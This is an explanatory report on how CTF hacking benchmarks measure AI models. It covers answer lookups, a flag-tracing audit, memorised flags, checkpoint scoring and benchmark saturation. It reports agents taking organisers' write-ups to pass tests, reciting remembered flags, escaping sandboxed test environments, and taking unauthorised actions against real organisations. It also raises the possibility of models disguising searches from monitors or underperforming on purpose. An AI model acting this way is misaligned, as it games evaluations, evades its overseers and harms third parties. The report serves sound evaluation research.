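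In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 was taking apart a program from GlacierCTF. After about 37 messages it noted that the work was getting complicated and that this was a known challenge. It found the organisers' solutions online, downloaded them and read the flag. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more than 200 messages trying to get past a filter on a website before it searched for a write-up. The write-up described a small change to the web address that the model had not tried, and the model used it to solve the challenge.

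Sonnet probably needed the help, at least in that run. Opus gave up so early that its run is weak evidence about whether it could have finished.

The baseline results give a range for the models' ability without lookup. If every agent that searched for an answer would otherwise have failed, the true rate is the clean-solve rate, 26.1%. If every one that passed would have passed anyway, the true rate is the full pass rate, 41.5%. (It could be slightly higher if some agents failed because they wasted time searching.)

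The strict instruction helps to narrow this range, because it prevented most lookups while the tasks stayed the same. Clean solves rose from 132 to 174:

(174 − 132) / 78 = 42 / 78 ≈ 54%

The extra clean solves offset about 54% of the baseline passes that were not clean. On this estimate, the models could solve 34.4% of the tasks without looking anything up, so lookup inflated the baseline pass rate by about 7 percentage points, not the full 15-point gap between passes and clean solves.

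Chance is unlikely to explain the rise. Kouremetis and colleagues found that when neither of two runs involved any attempt to find the answer, the result still changed between instructions 18.9% of the time. If each change is independent and equally likely to go either way, the standard deviation of the difference over 506 tasks is:

√(506 × 0.189) ≈ 10 solves

The rise of 42 is more than four times as large. But when a single model is tested on only 23 tasks, a difference of up to four solves could easily be due to chance.

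Some models improved much more than that. The table gives the number of passes out of 23, with clean solves in brackets.

| Model | Baseline | Milder instruction | Strict instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 (8) | 20 (20) | 14 (14) |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 (15) | 17 (17) | 16 (16) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 (15) | 17 (12) | 18 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 (2) | 11 (9) | 8 (7) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 (3) | 11 (10) | 10 (10) |
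| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 7 (2) | 10 (6) | 5 (4) |

Opus 4.8 is the clearest case. In the baseline, 11 of its 19 passes were not clean. Under the milder instruction, it solved 20 of the 23 tasks cleanly, so it must have solved at least eight of those 11 without looking up the answer.

A clean-solve rate can be misleading if nobody has told the model to avoid lookups. In the baseline, Opus 4.8 had eight clean solves to GPT-5.5's 15, mainly because Opus 4.8 looked things up more often. Under the milder instruction, Opus 4.8 was ahead by 20 to 17.

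Its clean solves fell from 20 to 14 under the strict instruction, which is harder to explain. The strict wording may have discouraged legitimate work, or the drop may be unusually bad luck.

### Results task by task

The results for individual tasks suggest that 54% is too high. On five tasks, every baseline pass was already clean, so there were no looked-up answers to replace, yet clean solves on those tasks rose by 14 in total under the strict instruction. That leaves a rise of 28 on the other 18 tasks, or 36% of the 78 passes that were not clean.

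The biggest gain was on *noisy-crc*, a cryptography task, where clean solves rose from 7 to 15. In the baseline, only two of the 22 models had tried to look up the answer, so preventing lookup can't explain the whole gain. The instruction may have made the agents more persistent, or developers may have updated their models between runs, which Kouremetis and colleagues mention as a limitation.

Three other cryptography tasks, *partial-tenacity*, *robust-cbc* and *failproof*, show the opposite pattern. They had 20 passes in the baseline, none clean. They also had no clean solves under the strict instruction and only one under the milder one. These 20 passes, about a quarter of the 78, probably do reflect an inability to solve the tasks cleanly, at least within a 30-minute limit.

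### Clean solves can still come from memory

None of these calculations separates skill from memory. The 23 tasks come from contests held between 2022 and 2024, so the models had probably seen many of the write-ups in training. If a model told not to search the web recalled a solution instead of looking it up, its result would move from the "not clean" row of the table to the "clean" row, just as if it had worked out the answer.

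The task that Qwen 3.6 Plus solved with a write-up, *diffecient*, requires two different inputs that produce the same result when put through a particular hash function. A hash function is a formula that turns any input into a short number. Researchers had already published a suitable pair, and the write-up repeats it. A model that remembered the pair could submit it without looking it up or finding a pair itself. No model solved this task cleanly in the baseline, but four did under the strict instruction. They may have used general knowledge of hash functions, memories of this challenge or new calculations.

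Standard methods for detecting memorised test material would not resolve this question, because they rely on patterns in results across a whole benchmark and, as Milner and colleagues point out, cannot show whether an individual solve came from memory. Repeating the three instructions in a live contest would be a better control, because any rise in clean solves there could not come from memory.

Some lookups may also go unnoticed. The strict instruction includes a warning that the test is monitored, which could lead a model to disguise a search instead of giving it up. The audit would then count too many solves as clean.

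### Remedies and what they cost

Cutting off the internet is the surest way to prevent online lookup, but it makes a test less realistic because attackers can use the web. In CAISI's tests, agents used the internet mostly to install software, but also to read documentation and use FactorDB, a public database of factorised numbers that can help with cryptography challenges. CAISI now lets agents in its hacking tests install packages and visit an approved list of sites. However, an agent in Lee and colleagues' web-search experiment got its flags by installing the benchmark's own package, which CAISI's rule might have allowed.

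AISI long accepted the risks of internet access in its tests of attacks on whole networks, because it wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with a model. It changed its approach after July 2026, when agents in 10 of 122 runs took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says testers will now have to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default.

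Testers also guard against leaks by isolating the test environment. They keep the solution and marking files off the agent's machine and block the agent's access to other systems. Removing a stray solution file does not make the test less realistic, since a real target would not have one, but blocking all outside connections makes it less realistic because the agent cannot download tools that an attacker would use.

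Isolation can also fail. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude models had gained access to real systems because a partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face that month, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment by using a previously unknown vulnerability.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to run hacking tests offline by default and to verify the isolation before each evaluation. Testers should have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision. Anthropic also wants them to check that every challenge can be solved, because an agent given an impossible task is more likely to go outside the permitted scope.

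Telling agents not to look up solutions takes little effort, and in Dreadnode's study it prevented most lookups. But an attacker would not tell an agent to avoid published solutions, and a rule that is too broad can forbid ordinary hacking work. CAISI once told agents on CVE-Bench not to look up "any additional information" about a vulnerability. Taken literally, this banned them from downloading the target's source code, which a human researcher would often do. CAISI has since rewritten the rule to allow such downloads.

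Anthropic also advises testers to tell an agent not to use the internet, rather than telling it that it has no access. In the July incidents, testers had told Claude it had no access when it did. Anthropic thinks this may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real.

Testers can also leave the internet on and report clean solves alongside total passes, but they then have to audit every run and decide how to score passes that used a looked-up answer. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, with 40 clean solves, 30 passes using looked-up answers and 30 failures. Counting the lookups as failures gives a score of 40%, while discarding them gives 40 out of 70, or 57%. Neither figure shows how many of the looked-up tasks the agent could have solved itself, so the tester would do better to rerun those tasks without internet access.

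Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed reports from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, the four developers in their study that test hacking ability. None of the reports mentions an audit of the hacking results for cheating. The scores may not be inflated, since a well-isolated test would have prevented most lookups. But without an audit, readers need to know whether the agents had internet access.

A clean-solve rate also leaves out the ability to adapt public exploits, which matters for risk. Criminals often attack software with known flaws, so an agent that can find a public exploit and make it work on a new target is useful to them. An agent that adapts a published method to the live server is doing part of a real attacker's job, whereas copying a flag from a write-up requires much less skill. Dreadnode's audit counts both as passes that are not clean.

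## What the record of a run shows about how the flag was obtained

Dreadnode's audit looked for agents that tried to find a published or leaked answer. But an agent can follow every rule and still get a flag without attacking anything, for example because the designer left it in plain view. In August 2026, Milner and colleagues published CTF-Abacus, a program that checks whether the run record contains an attack that explains how the agent got the flag.

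### How CTF-Abacus traces a flag

CTF-Abacus reads runs made with D-CIPHER, a scaffold in which one model plans and others carry out the commands. It works as follows:

1. It puts all the actions in order of time and cuts the record into steps. Each step is an action, such as a command, together with its result.
2. An AI judge labels each step with a technique and with one of five phases of an attack: preparation, information gathering, vulnerability analysis, exploitation and post-exploitation (what an attacker does after getting in).
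3. The judge looks for the first step that really exploits the target.
4. The program finds the first place where the flag appears and notes its source.
5. The source of the flag, and whether an exploit came before it, decide the verdict.

| Where the flag first appears | Exploit before it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| In the target's output | Yes | Earned |
| In the target's output | No | No visible exploit |
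| In an outside source, such as a write-up | Makes no difference | Looked up |
| In the model's own reasoning | Makes no difference | People decide whether the model derived, recalled or guessed it, or whether it leaked |

Take the invented library challenge again, in which changing the number in a web address opens another reader's receipt. An earned flag could leave this record:

| Step | Action | Result | Phase |
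|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Log in as a guest and open a receipt | The address ends in 1042 | Information gathering |
| 2 | Change 1042 to 1041 | A stranger's receipt | Exploitation |
| 3 | Change 1041 to 1 | The head librarian's receipt, with the flag | Exploitation |

The first exploit is step 2 and the flag appears in step 3, so the agent earned it.

Now suppose the designer accidentally left a test note containing the flag in the login page's source code. Another agent downloads the page in step 1, sees the flag and submits it in step 2. The flag came from the target, but no exploit came before it, so CTF-Abacus does not count it as earned. Both agents would get 50 points on the contest's scoring page.

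Milner and colleagues tried a simpler program, a keyword search looking only at the command that produced the flag. It marked as suspicious 28.2% of the earned solves and 29.0% of the flags with no good explanation. It was useless for separating the two groups because the same command can be legitimate analysis in one challenge and reveal an exposed flag in another.

### Where 1,056 flags came from

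The study covered six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each attempted 240 challenges from four sets: InterCode-CTF, Cybench, a Hack The Box set, and CTFTiny, a selection of 50 NYU challenges. An attempt failed if it cost more than $3. Milner and colleagues collected 1,435 attempts, set aside 47 that they could not evaluate, and found 1,056 flags in the rest.

| How the model got the flag | Flags | Share |
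|---|---|---|
| After a visible exploit | 770 | 72.9% |
| From the target, with no visible exploit | 151 | 14.3% |
| Derived in its reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Recalled from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

A derived flag is one the model worked out in its reasoning, for instance by decoding a short message without running code. People reviewed all 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning and judged that 115 were derived and nine were recalled.

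Lookup was far rarer than in Dreadnode's baseline, probably because D-CIPHER does not come with a web search tool.

The share of flags with a visible exploit ranged from 62% to 87%, depending on the set. The table gives the six models' median share, which can differ slightly from the overall share.

| Challenge set | Attempts that produced a flag | Flags with a visible exploit |
|---|---|---|
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% |
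| Hack The Box | 87% | 81% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% |

When Milner and colleagues counted only flags with a visible exploit, every model's score fell, by between 17.4% and 22.6%. These must be percentage points, because 27% of all the flags lacked a visible exploit, so the average relative fall would be about 27%, above that range.

The models' order changed too, with a rank correlation of 0.60 between the two ways of scoring, where 1 would mean the same order. Only models that had scored within about five points of each other could change places, because the biggest and smallest falls differ by 5.2 points. The size of the fall depended much more on the set of challenges than on the model.

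Models found at least one flag in 196 of the 240 challenges. In 46.4% of these, every flag followed a visible exploit, and in 13.3% none did. The remaining 40.3% were mixed, so one agent may attack a target properly while another finds a shorter way to the same flag.

All six models got the flag in *Robust-cbc* without the intended attack because the challenge exposes the flag. It is one of the challenges where no run shows an exploit before the model gets the flag, and one of the three cryptography tasks on which Dreadnode found no clean solves in its baseline.

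### Recalled flags and remembered methods

The count of nine recalled flags out of 1,056 may understate the role of memorised solutions, because CTF-Abacus can detect a memorised flag only if the model produces it before the target does. If a model remembers the steps of a solution and carries them out, the record looks like an honest solve. In *target_practice*, for example, a model that entered the right address from memory would get the verdict "earned".

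*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested recall directly by giving models only the description of a reverse-engineering challenge, without the program, and asking for the flag. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for two of the 27 picoCTF challenges (7.4%), while GPT-5 and Codex gave no exact flags. No model gave the exact flag for any of the 61 NYU challenges.

Partial matches were more common on picoCTF. On about a quarter of the challenges, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 gave an answer that shared at least four characters in a row with the flag. A partial match is weaker evidence that a model memorized the flag, because many flags spell out a phrase about the challenge that a model could guess.

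The researchers also renamed challenges or reworded their descriptions, then reran three models on challenges the models had already solved. On the NYU set, Opus 4.7 lost 7.7% of its solves with either change, Codex lost 12.5% to 18.8%, and GPT-5 lost 25% to 30%. On picoCTF, no model lost more than 5%.

Scores would fall like this if the name or description had been triggering a memory of the solution. But the models had only one attempt at each version, and *Reveree* does not report a rerun of the unchanged challenges. A model that solves a challenge in 70% of its attempts would fail 30% of reruns by chance. The picoCTF challenges are easier, so models probably solve them more reliably, which could explain why those scores barely moved.

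Testers can prevent a model from answering with a flag it remembers by changing the flag. *Mako* (2026), which describes an agent for attacking websites, uses a new random flag each time it builds a challenge.

### When the verdict can mislead

An agent that gets a flag without a visible exploit has not necessarily cheated. The agent that read the library's login page did nothing wrong, and a beginner's challenge may ask the player to find a flag in a file. Milner and colleagues accept that on trivial or faulty challenges an exploit can look like a shortcut, and that human reviewers cannot always tell the two apart.

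The re-scoring also counted the 115 derived flags as failures, although people had judged that the models worked them out. These make up 40% of the 286 flags for which the models lost credit. If they counted as solves, scores would fall by an average of about 12 points instead of 21.

Some agents took shortcuts when the test was broken. In one InterCode-CTF run, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to download a program and use its help option, but the download kept failing. The agent then described the challenge as well known and gave the flag from memory. In *Back to the Past*, a Cybench task, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target website, so it took the flag from the organisers' write-up on GitHub. Neither agent could have solved its challenge as intended. A tester who counted only flags would have recorded two solves and missed the broken set-ups.

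The verdicts also depend on AI judges. Claude Opus 4.8, itself one of the six models tested, and GPT-5.6 Sol each labelled every run, and the figures above use Claude's labels. Security researchers then judged a sample of 92 flags without seeing the AI's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the "earned" verdicts and 86.7% of the "no visible exploit" verdicts.

Those percentages and the sample size fit 72 out of 77 and 13 out of 15. If the people were right each time and the same error rates held for the whole study, about 50 flags would lose their "earned" verdict and about 20 would gain it, so the earned share would fall only from 73% to 70%. But 15 flags are too few to measure the second error rate well.

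The $3 limit is a bigger problem for the Cybench results, where the median model got a flag in only 36% of its attempts. In the tests by Kouremetis and colleagues, which had a time limit but no reported cost limit, Opus 4.8 cleanly solved 20 of 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks.

The scaffold may also have held the models back. According to *D-CIPHER* (2025), the models that carry out commands see only their last five exchanges by default. Benkraouda and colleagues, who used the same scaffold, raised the spending limit from $3 to $5 for attempts that had reached it. This turned only about four of Opus 4.7's 28 failures and three of GPT-5's 29 into successes. But $5 is still a small budget, since AISI's attempts at its full token limit cost about $10 on average.

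A low spending limit probably also makes Cybench's flags look less trustworthy than they would in longer runs, because reading an exposed flag costs little while a long exploit may exhaust the budget. About 31% of the Cybench flags (roughly 27 of 86) had neither a visible exploit nor a verified derivation, and six of those came from *Robust-cbc* alone. If a larger budget doubled the number of flags and every new one had a visible exploit or a verified derivation, the share with neither would fall to about 15%.

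### Giving credit for partial progress

Run records can also show how far a failed attempt got. A pass-or-fail score gives a zero both to an agent that never found the website and to one that got stuck on the last step. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) counts 11 benchmarks that use pass-or-fail scores or pass@k, and only four that give credit for intermediate stages.

Cybench's subtasks give partial credit, but their questions also guide the agent. With checkpoint scoring, the agent works without hints, and a grader afterwards checks the run record against a list of milestones, such as finding a password or gaining initial access to the target.

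In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (April 2026), Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues used this method in their benchmark, DeepRed. It has ten challenges, each a complete virtual machine that the agent attacks from another machine over a private network. They took the checkpoints from public write-ups of the challenges. They tested ten models, running each three times on every challenge with up to 60 steps per run.

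In early tests, no agent captured the final flag on any of the ten machines, so a pass-or-fail score would have shown no difference between models. But the models completed different shares of the checkpoints, with GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaging 35% and the other nine between 5% and 22%.

The researchers excluded any model that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens, so these results do not show what the best models of April 2026 could do. Because every checkpoint counts the same and agents did best on early steps, such as finding out which services were running, 35% does not mean that an agent was a third of the way to a successful attack.

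Marking the records by hand took people up to an hour each, even after practice. The researchers therefore had one AI model summarise each record and another mark the checkpoints. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often two markers agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of checkpoints and would agree on 55% by chance, kappa is 0.35/0.45, or 0.78. The human markers in the study also had an average kappa of 0.78 with each other, and the best pair of AI models reached 0.72 with the humans.

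That result may be slightly inflated, since the researchers chose the best of 12 combinations. Agreement depended heavily on which model wrote the summaries. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote them, agreement was worse than chance whichever model did the marking.

Checkpoints taken from one write-up can also miss other valid solutions. Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw no such case in the records they marked by hand, but a stronger agent might find a route that is not in the write-up.

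Partial progress can be much higher than the success rate. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) read the records of 360 runs in which agents tried to exploit known flaws in real software. Depending on the agent and model, the average run completed 42% to 60% of the milestones, but only 7% to 32% of runs succeeded. About three-quarters of the failures came in the middle of the attack, when the agent had to confirm where it could reach the flaw or make the exploit work.

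The same study shows the advantage of having a flag. The agents reported 132 successes, but the researchers accepted only 69. In a CTF, the scoring program would at least reject claims without the right string.

A model can reach more stages of a challenge than other models and still solve fewer challenges. Benkraouda and colleagues divided reverse engineering into eight stages, from identifying the file type to producing the flag. Of the nine models they tested, Codex reached the most stages, 62% on average, but solved the fewest challenges, 45%. Opus 4.7 solved the most challenges, 62%, but reached only 56% of the stages.

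On picoCTF, the agent recognised the program's main algorithm more often in failed runs (95%) than in successful ones (77%). Many of these challenges are easy enough to solve without understanding the whole program, and a model that remembered the flag would have even less reason to analyse it.

An AI judge can also mark the quality of the method. Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, had a model compare each run with an expert's write-up on six skills, such as understanding the flaw, technical accuracy and efficiency. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32 of the 50 CTFTiny challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 24, but Pro got the higher average mark for method. Such marks can help a developer improve an agent, but they could be misleading as a measure of risk, because an attacker can break in with a clumsy method.

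## What a near-perfect score can and cannot show

A tester may learn very little from a perfect score, even if the model captured every flag without cheating. A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them, and several of the main CTF sets were saturated by the spring of 2026.

### From 10% to 100% in two years

The best Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Most models scored below 25% in late 2024, and scores rose steeply in the second half of 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 100% on 35 of the tasks, as did Opus 4.6 after Anthropic corrected the marking.

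Memorised solutions could have inflated these numbers, but Irregular saw a similar jump on private tasks. On its hard tasks, success rates were close to zero until mid-2025 and reached about 60% by late autumn. Irregular credits better reasoning, training data and scaffolds. Each point on its curve averages the best models of the time, so the rise doesn't show how much any one model improved.

Live contests support the same conclusion. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in elite competitions, and it came 25th in one of the year's hardest, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. The teams just above and below it ranked third and seventh in the world. The same model had scored only 27% on OpenAI's own CTFs that August, so a model can score low in one set-up and do well in another.

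OpenAI's CTF results show how quickly a test can fill up.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's CTF result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 27% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 76% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Saturated |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7% on a new, harder set |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Not run, because OpenAI had retired the test |

GPT-5.5 did so well on the older professional-level set that OpenAI didn't test the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro on it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI built a new set of 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved, even with a lot of computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the maximum on this set in the first results OpenAI published for it.

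Choosing challenges this way makes GPT-5.3-Codex, the model used for the selection, look worse than it is. Some of its failures were bad luck, and it would solve a few of those challenges on a second try. Comparing it with Sol on the new set would therefore exaggerate the progress between them. Comparisons with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 are less affected because neither was used for the selection, though both may share some of GPT-5.3-Codex's weaknesses.

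OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) lists cyber tests under two headings, one for tests that inform the Critical level and one for additional information. OpenAI has dropped the heading for tests of the High level, where it used to report its CTF scores.

### Why the last few points say so little

A simple model from exam theory shows what goes wrong near the top of a scale. Suppose that the chance *p* of solving a task depends only on the gap between the AI model's ability, *θ*, and the task's difficulty, *b*:

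*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. As ability rises, *p* grows at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), so the curve is steepest in the middle and almost flat near 100%. The result of a single attempt also varies by chance, with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Statisticians measure the information in one attempt as the square of the slope divided by the variance:

[*p*(1 − *p*)]² / [*p*(1 − *p*)] = *p*(1 − *p*)

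The last column of the table shows the effect of an improvement that doubles a model's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

| Chance of success | Information per attempt | Attempts needed to match one at 50% | Chance after the odds double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 | 67% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 | 94.7% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 25 | 99.5% |

On a test of 35 tasks, doubling a model's odds of solving a task would add about six solves if its success rate started at 50%. If the rate started at 99%, the gain would be about a sixth of a solve, which is too small to distinguish from luck.

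Even a perfect model may score below 100% on a real test. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that faults such as wrong problem statements can put the last few points out of reach or leave them to chance. For this reason, Epoch AI scales the results of one test of real software to a maximum of 95%, and it suspects that even this is too high.

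The scoring rule can also make a test saturate sooner. OpenAI ran each of its professional CTF challenges 16 times and reported pass@12. A model that solves a challenge in only 30% of its attempts has a 98.6% chance (1 − 0.7^12) of solving it at least once in 12 attempts. GPT-5.5 could therefore have saturated the test while failing many single attempts, and a pass@1 score might have left room to measure the next model.

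AISI ran into the same ceiling when it tried to measure how long a task the newest models can complete. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. That estimate depends on success rates falling as tasks get longer. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. With so few failures on the longest tasks, the data do little to limit how high the estimates could be, so the error bars extend far upwards.

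### What 35 out of 35 proves

Mythos Preview's perfect score does not mean that it would solve every challenge like those in Cybench. Suppose the 35 tasks were a random sample of similar challenges, and the model would fail a share *f* of all such challenges. The chance of a perfect score would be (1 − *f*)^35. This chance drops to 5% when:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/35) ≈ 0.082

At 95% confidence, the model could still fail as many as 8% of similar challenges. To get that limit below 1%, a tester would need a perfect score on 299 different challenges.

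Anthropic ran 350 attempts, ten on each of the 35 tasks. Repeating a task tests only whether the model can solve it again, so these attempts don't support the 0.9% limit that 350 separate challenges would suggest. If Mythos Preview could not solve some kind of challenge that Cybench leaves out, it would still have succeeded in all 350 attempts.

The repeats do show that the model is reliable on the tasks it was given. If it solves a task ten times out of ten, its success rate on that task is at least 74%, again at 95% confidence, because a model with a lower rate would solve it ten times in a row less than 5% of the time.

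Even the 8% limit is too optimistic, because the tasks are not a random sample. Zhang and colleagues picked the contests partly for convenience, and Cybench has so few binary-exploitation tasks that a perfect score is weak evidence about that skill. It includes only tasks that at least one human team solved during a contest. Anthropic then dropped five tasks because of problems with its infrastructure, and tasks that are hard to run may also be unusual in other ways. Solutions to all the tasks have been public for years.

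### Different models, same score

If every new model passes a rule-out test, the test can't rule out hacking risk for any of them, and the developer needs other evidence. The test also can no longer rank the strongest models. Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6 at exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, but the two tie on Cybench, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 96%, is only four points behind.

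A dispute over GPT-5.5 shows how such ties can mislead people outside the companies. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected other companies to need another six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Within weeks, AISI found that GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on CTFs and almost as well on a simulated company network. Axios concluded that defenders were losing their head start faster than expected. Others decided that Anthropic had exaggerated, since GPT-5.5 was generally available and no catastrophe had followed.

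Epoch AI tried to settle the question in June 2026 by combining about fifteen cyber tests into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Epoch AI says the models had looked alike because many of the tests first used to compare them were close to saturated, and because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5.

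AISI's CTF comparison illustrates the second problem, since it used the early Mythos Preview. Both models scored about 70% on the expert tasks, well below the ceiling, but the set was small. OpenAI gives a 16-point margin of error for an AISI result on expert tasks, and the percentages it quotes fit a set of 21 tasks, so the gap between the two models is less than one task. AISI's easier tasks were saturated. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 solved 99% of the tasks one level below expert.

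The size of Mythos Preview's lead on the index is also uncertain. Epoch AI puts it between three and 13 months ahead of the trend with 90% confidence, and GPT-5.5 between one and five, so the ranges overlap. Much of Mythos Preview's improvement comes from large jumps on four tests. Epoch AI still calls it much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, and the newer, unsaturated tests support this. Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding the flaws to exploit, partly because no unsaturated test measured that skill.

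The new tests may not stay useful for long. ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, was one of the two fresh tests that Epoch AI named in June. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on it, even at the lowest reasoning effort tried. Two models had also solved AISI's hardest cyber range by December, the institute reports alongside its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, warns that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

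### What a saturated test is still good for

A perfect score still establishes a minimum level of skill. Mythos Preview can reliably solve 35 professional-level challenges, most of which no 2024 model could solve. If it looked up no solutions and remembered few, an evaluator can skip testing for basic exploitation skills and spend the money on harder targets.

The test can also catch a decline. If a model's true success rate is 99%, three or more failures in 35 single attempts would happen by chance only about one time in 200. A developer who sees that result in a new version has good reason to look for a cause. The scaffold may have broken, new safety training may have made the model refuse the task, or the model may be failing on purpose. None of these would make the model less dangerous in the hands of someone who could get around the problem.

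Saturation depends on the model as well as the test. Cybench is saturated for Mythos Preview, but the 32-billion-parameter model that Zhuo and colleagues trained on old challenges scored only 17.5%, so the test still has plenty of room to measure progress in small models and models with downloadable weights. These models matter for risk because more people can run them, and a developer cannot withdraw weights that people have already copied. By tracking them on a public set of challenges, testers can see roughly how long a skill takes to spread from the most expensive models to the cheapest.

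OpenAI used its new CTF set in this way for the two smaller GPT-5.6 models. Terra beat GPT-5.5 but not Sol. Luna did not beat GPT-5.5, but it did beat GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had rated High a few months earlier, in March.

The scores also helped OpenAI avoid some expensive testing of its smaller models, Terra and Luna. To rule out the Critical level for Sol, OpenAI had it spend days looking for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, and Sol produced no complete exploit. OpenAI then applied the same conclusion to Terra and Luna because they were smaller and did worse on tests such as the CTF set. This inference is reasonable if models rank the same on CTFs as they do on real software, but it would fail for a small model trained heavily on exploit-writing and little else.

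Testers can also make an old test harder by limiting the resources models can use. AISI limits agents to 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates the length of tasks they can complete, because without the limit they succeed too often for it to make an estimate. With the limit, AISI could still follow the trend. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed well above both trends.

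Any tight token limit makes the result understate what a model can do. A capped score is closer to a measure of efficiency, which still affects how many targets an attacker can afford to try.

### Whether the warning came in time

A saturated test was still useful if scores rose early enough for developers to prepare. The table shows CTF results alongside what developers did at about the same time.

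| Date | CTF scores | Developers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| November–December 2025 | 76% on OpenAI's set, 82% on Cybench | OpenAI starts planning as though each new model could be High |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 solves all of Cybench, on the corrected marking | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High and adds safeguards; Anthropic releases Opus 4.6 with better misuse detection |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview solves all of Cybench; GPT-5.5 saturates OpenAI's older set | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview; OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 with extra limits on large-scale vulnerability research |
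| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol scores 96.7% on OpenAI's new set | OpenAI first releases GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners |
| August–September 2026 | OpenAI retires its set | OpenAI rates Astra Critical, tightens its security and releases the model |

For the High level, the warning came in time, since OpenAI saw its models' CTF scores jump about three months before it first treated a model as High. There is good evidence that the jump influenced the company, because OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) uses it as the example of how fast abilities were growing, just before setting out the new plan. By 5 March 2026, OpenAI had extended the safeguards to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4, according to *GPT-5.4 System Card*, a web summary of OpenAI's report.

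CTFs gave no usable warning of the Critical level. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% and OpenAI judged it to be below Critical, so a Critical model could score at most 3.3 points higher. No threshold in that range could have reliably identified Astra. OpenAI had to rely on newer tests and expert assessments, which prompted concern only when staff were already using the model.

Most of the other decisions in the table had little to do with CTFs. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what it could do to real software. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the request of the US government. OpenAI also brought in strict controls on its own training and testing after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, shortly before it concluded that Astra might be Critical.

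Real misuse also began well before models reached near-perfect scores. By the time Cybench scores reached 82%, a state-sponsored group had already used Claude to help with reconnaissance, exploits and handling stolen data, while people chose the targets and checked the work. Irregular describes the model's output as sometimes wrong but useful to a skilled team. A developer who waited for a perfect score would have acted too late. The steep rise through the middle of the scale was the useful signal, and that is also the range where each task provides the most information.

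Published scores may lag behind what a determined group can do. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his firm's agents passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human expertise. By the last quarter of 2025, Armadin had concluded that these tests were "totally saturated". Slater has a commercial interest in the claim, and Axios gives no scores to support it. But if the claim is true, a specialist firm saturated these tests months before Anthropic reported a perfect score on Cybench, and a well-funded attacker could have done the same in secret.

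## Whether puzzle scores predict attacks on real software

A high CTF score matters for risk only if a model that solves puzzles can also attack the software people use. Researchers can now check this directly, because several newer tests use flaws from real programs and some models have been tested on both these and CTF puzzles.

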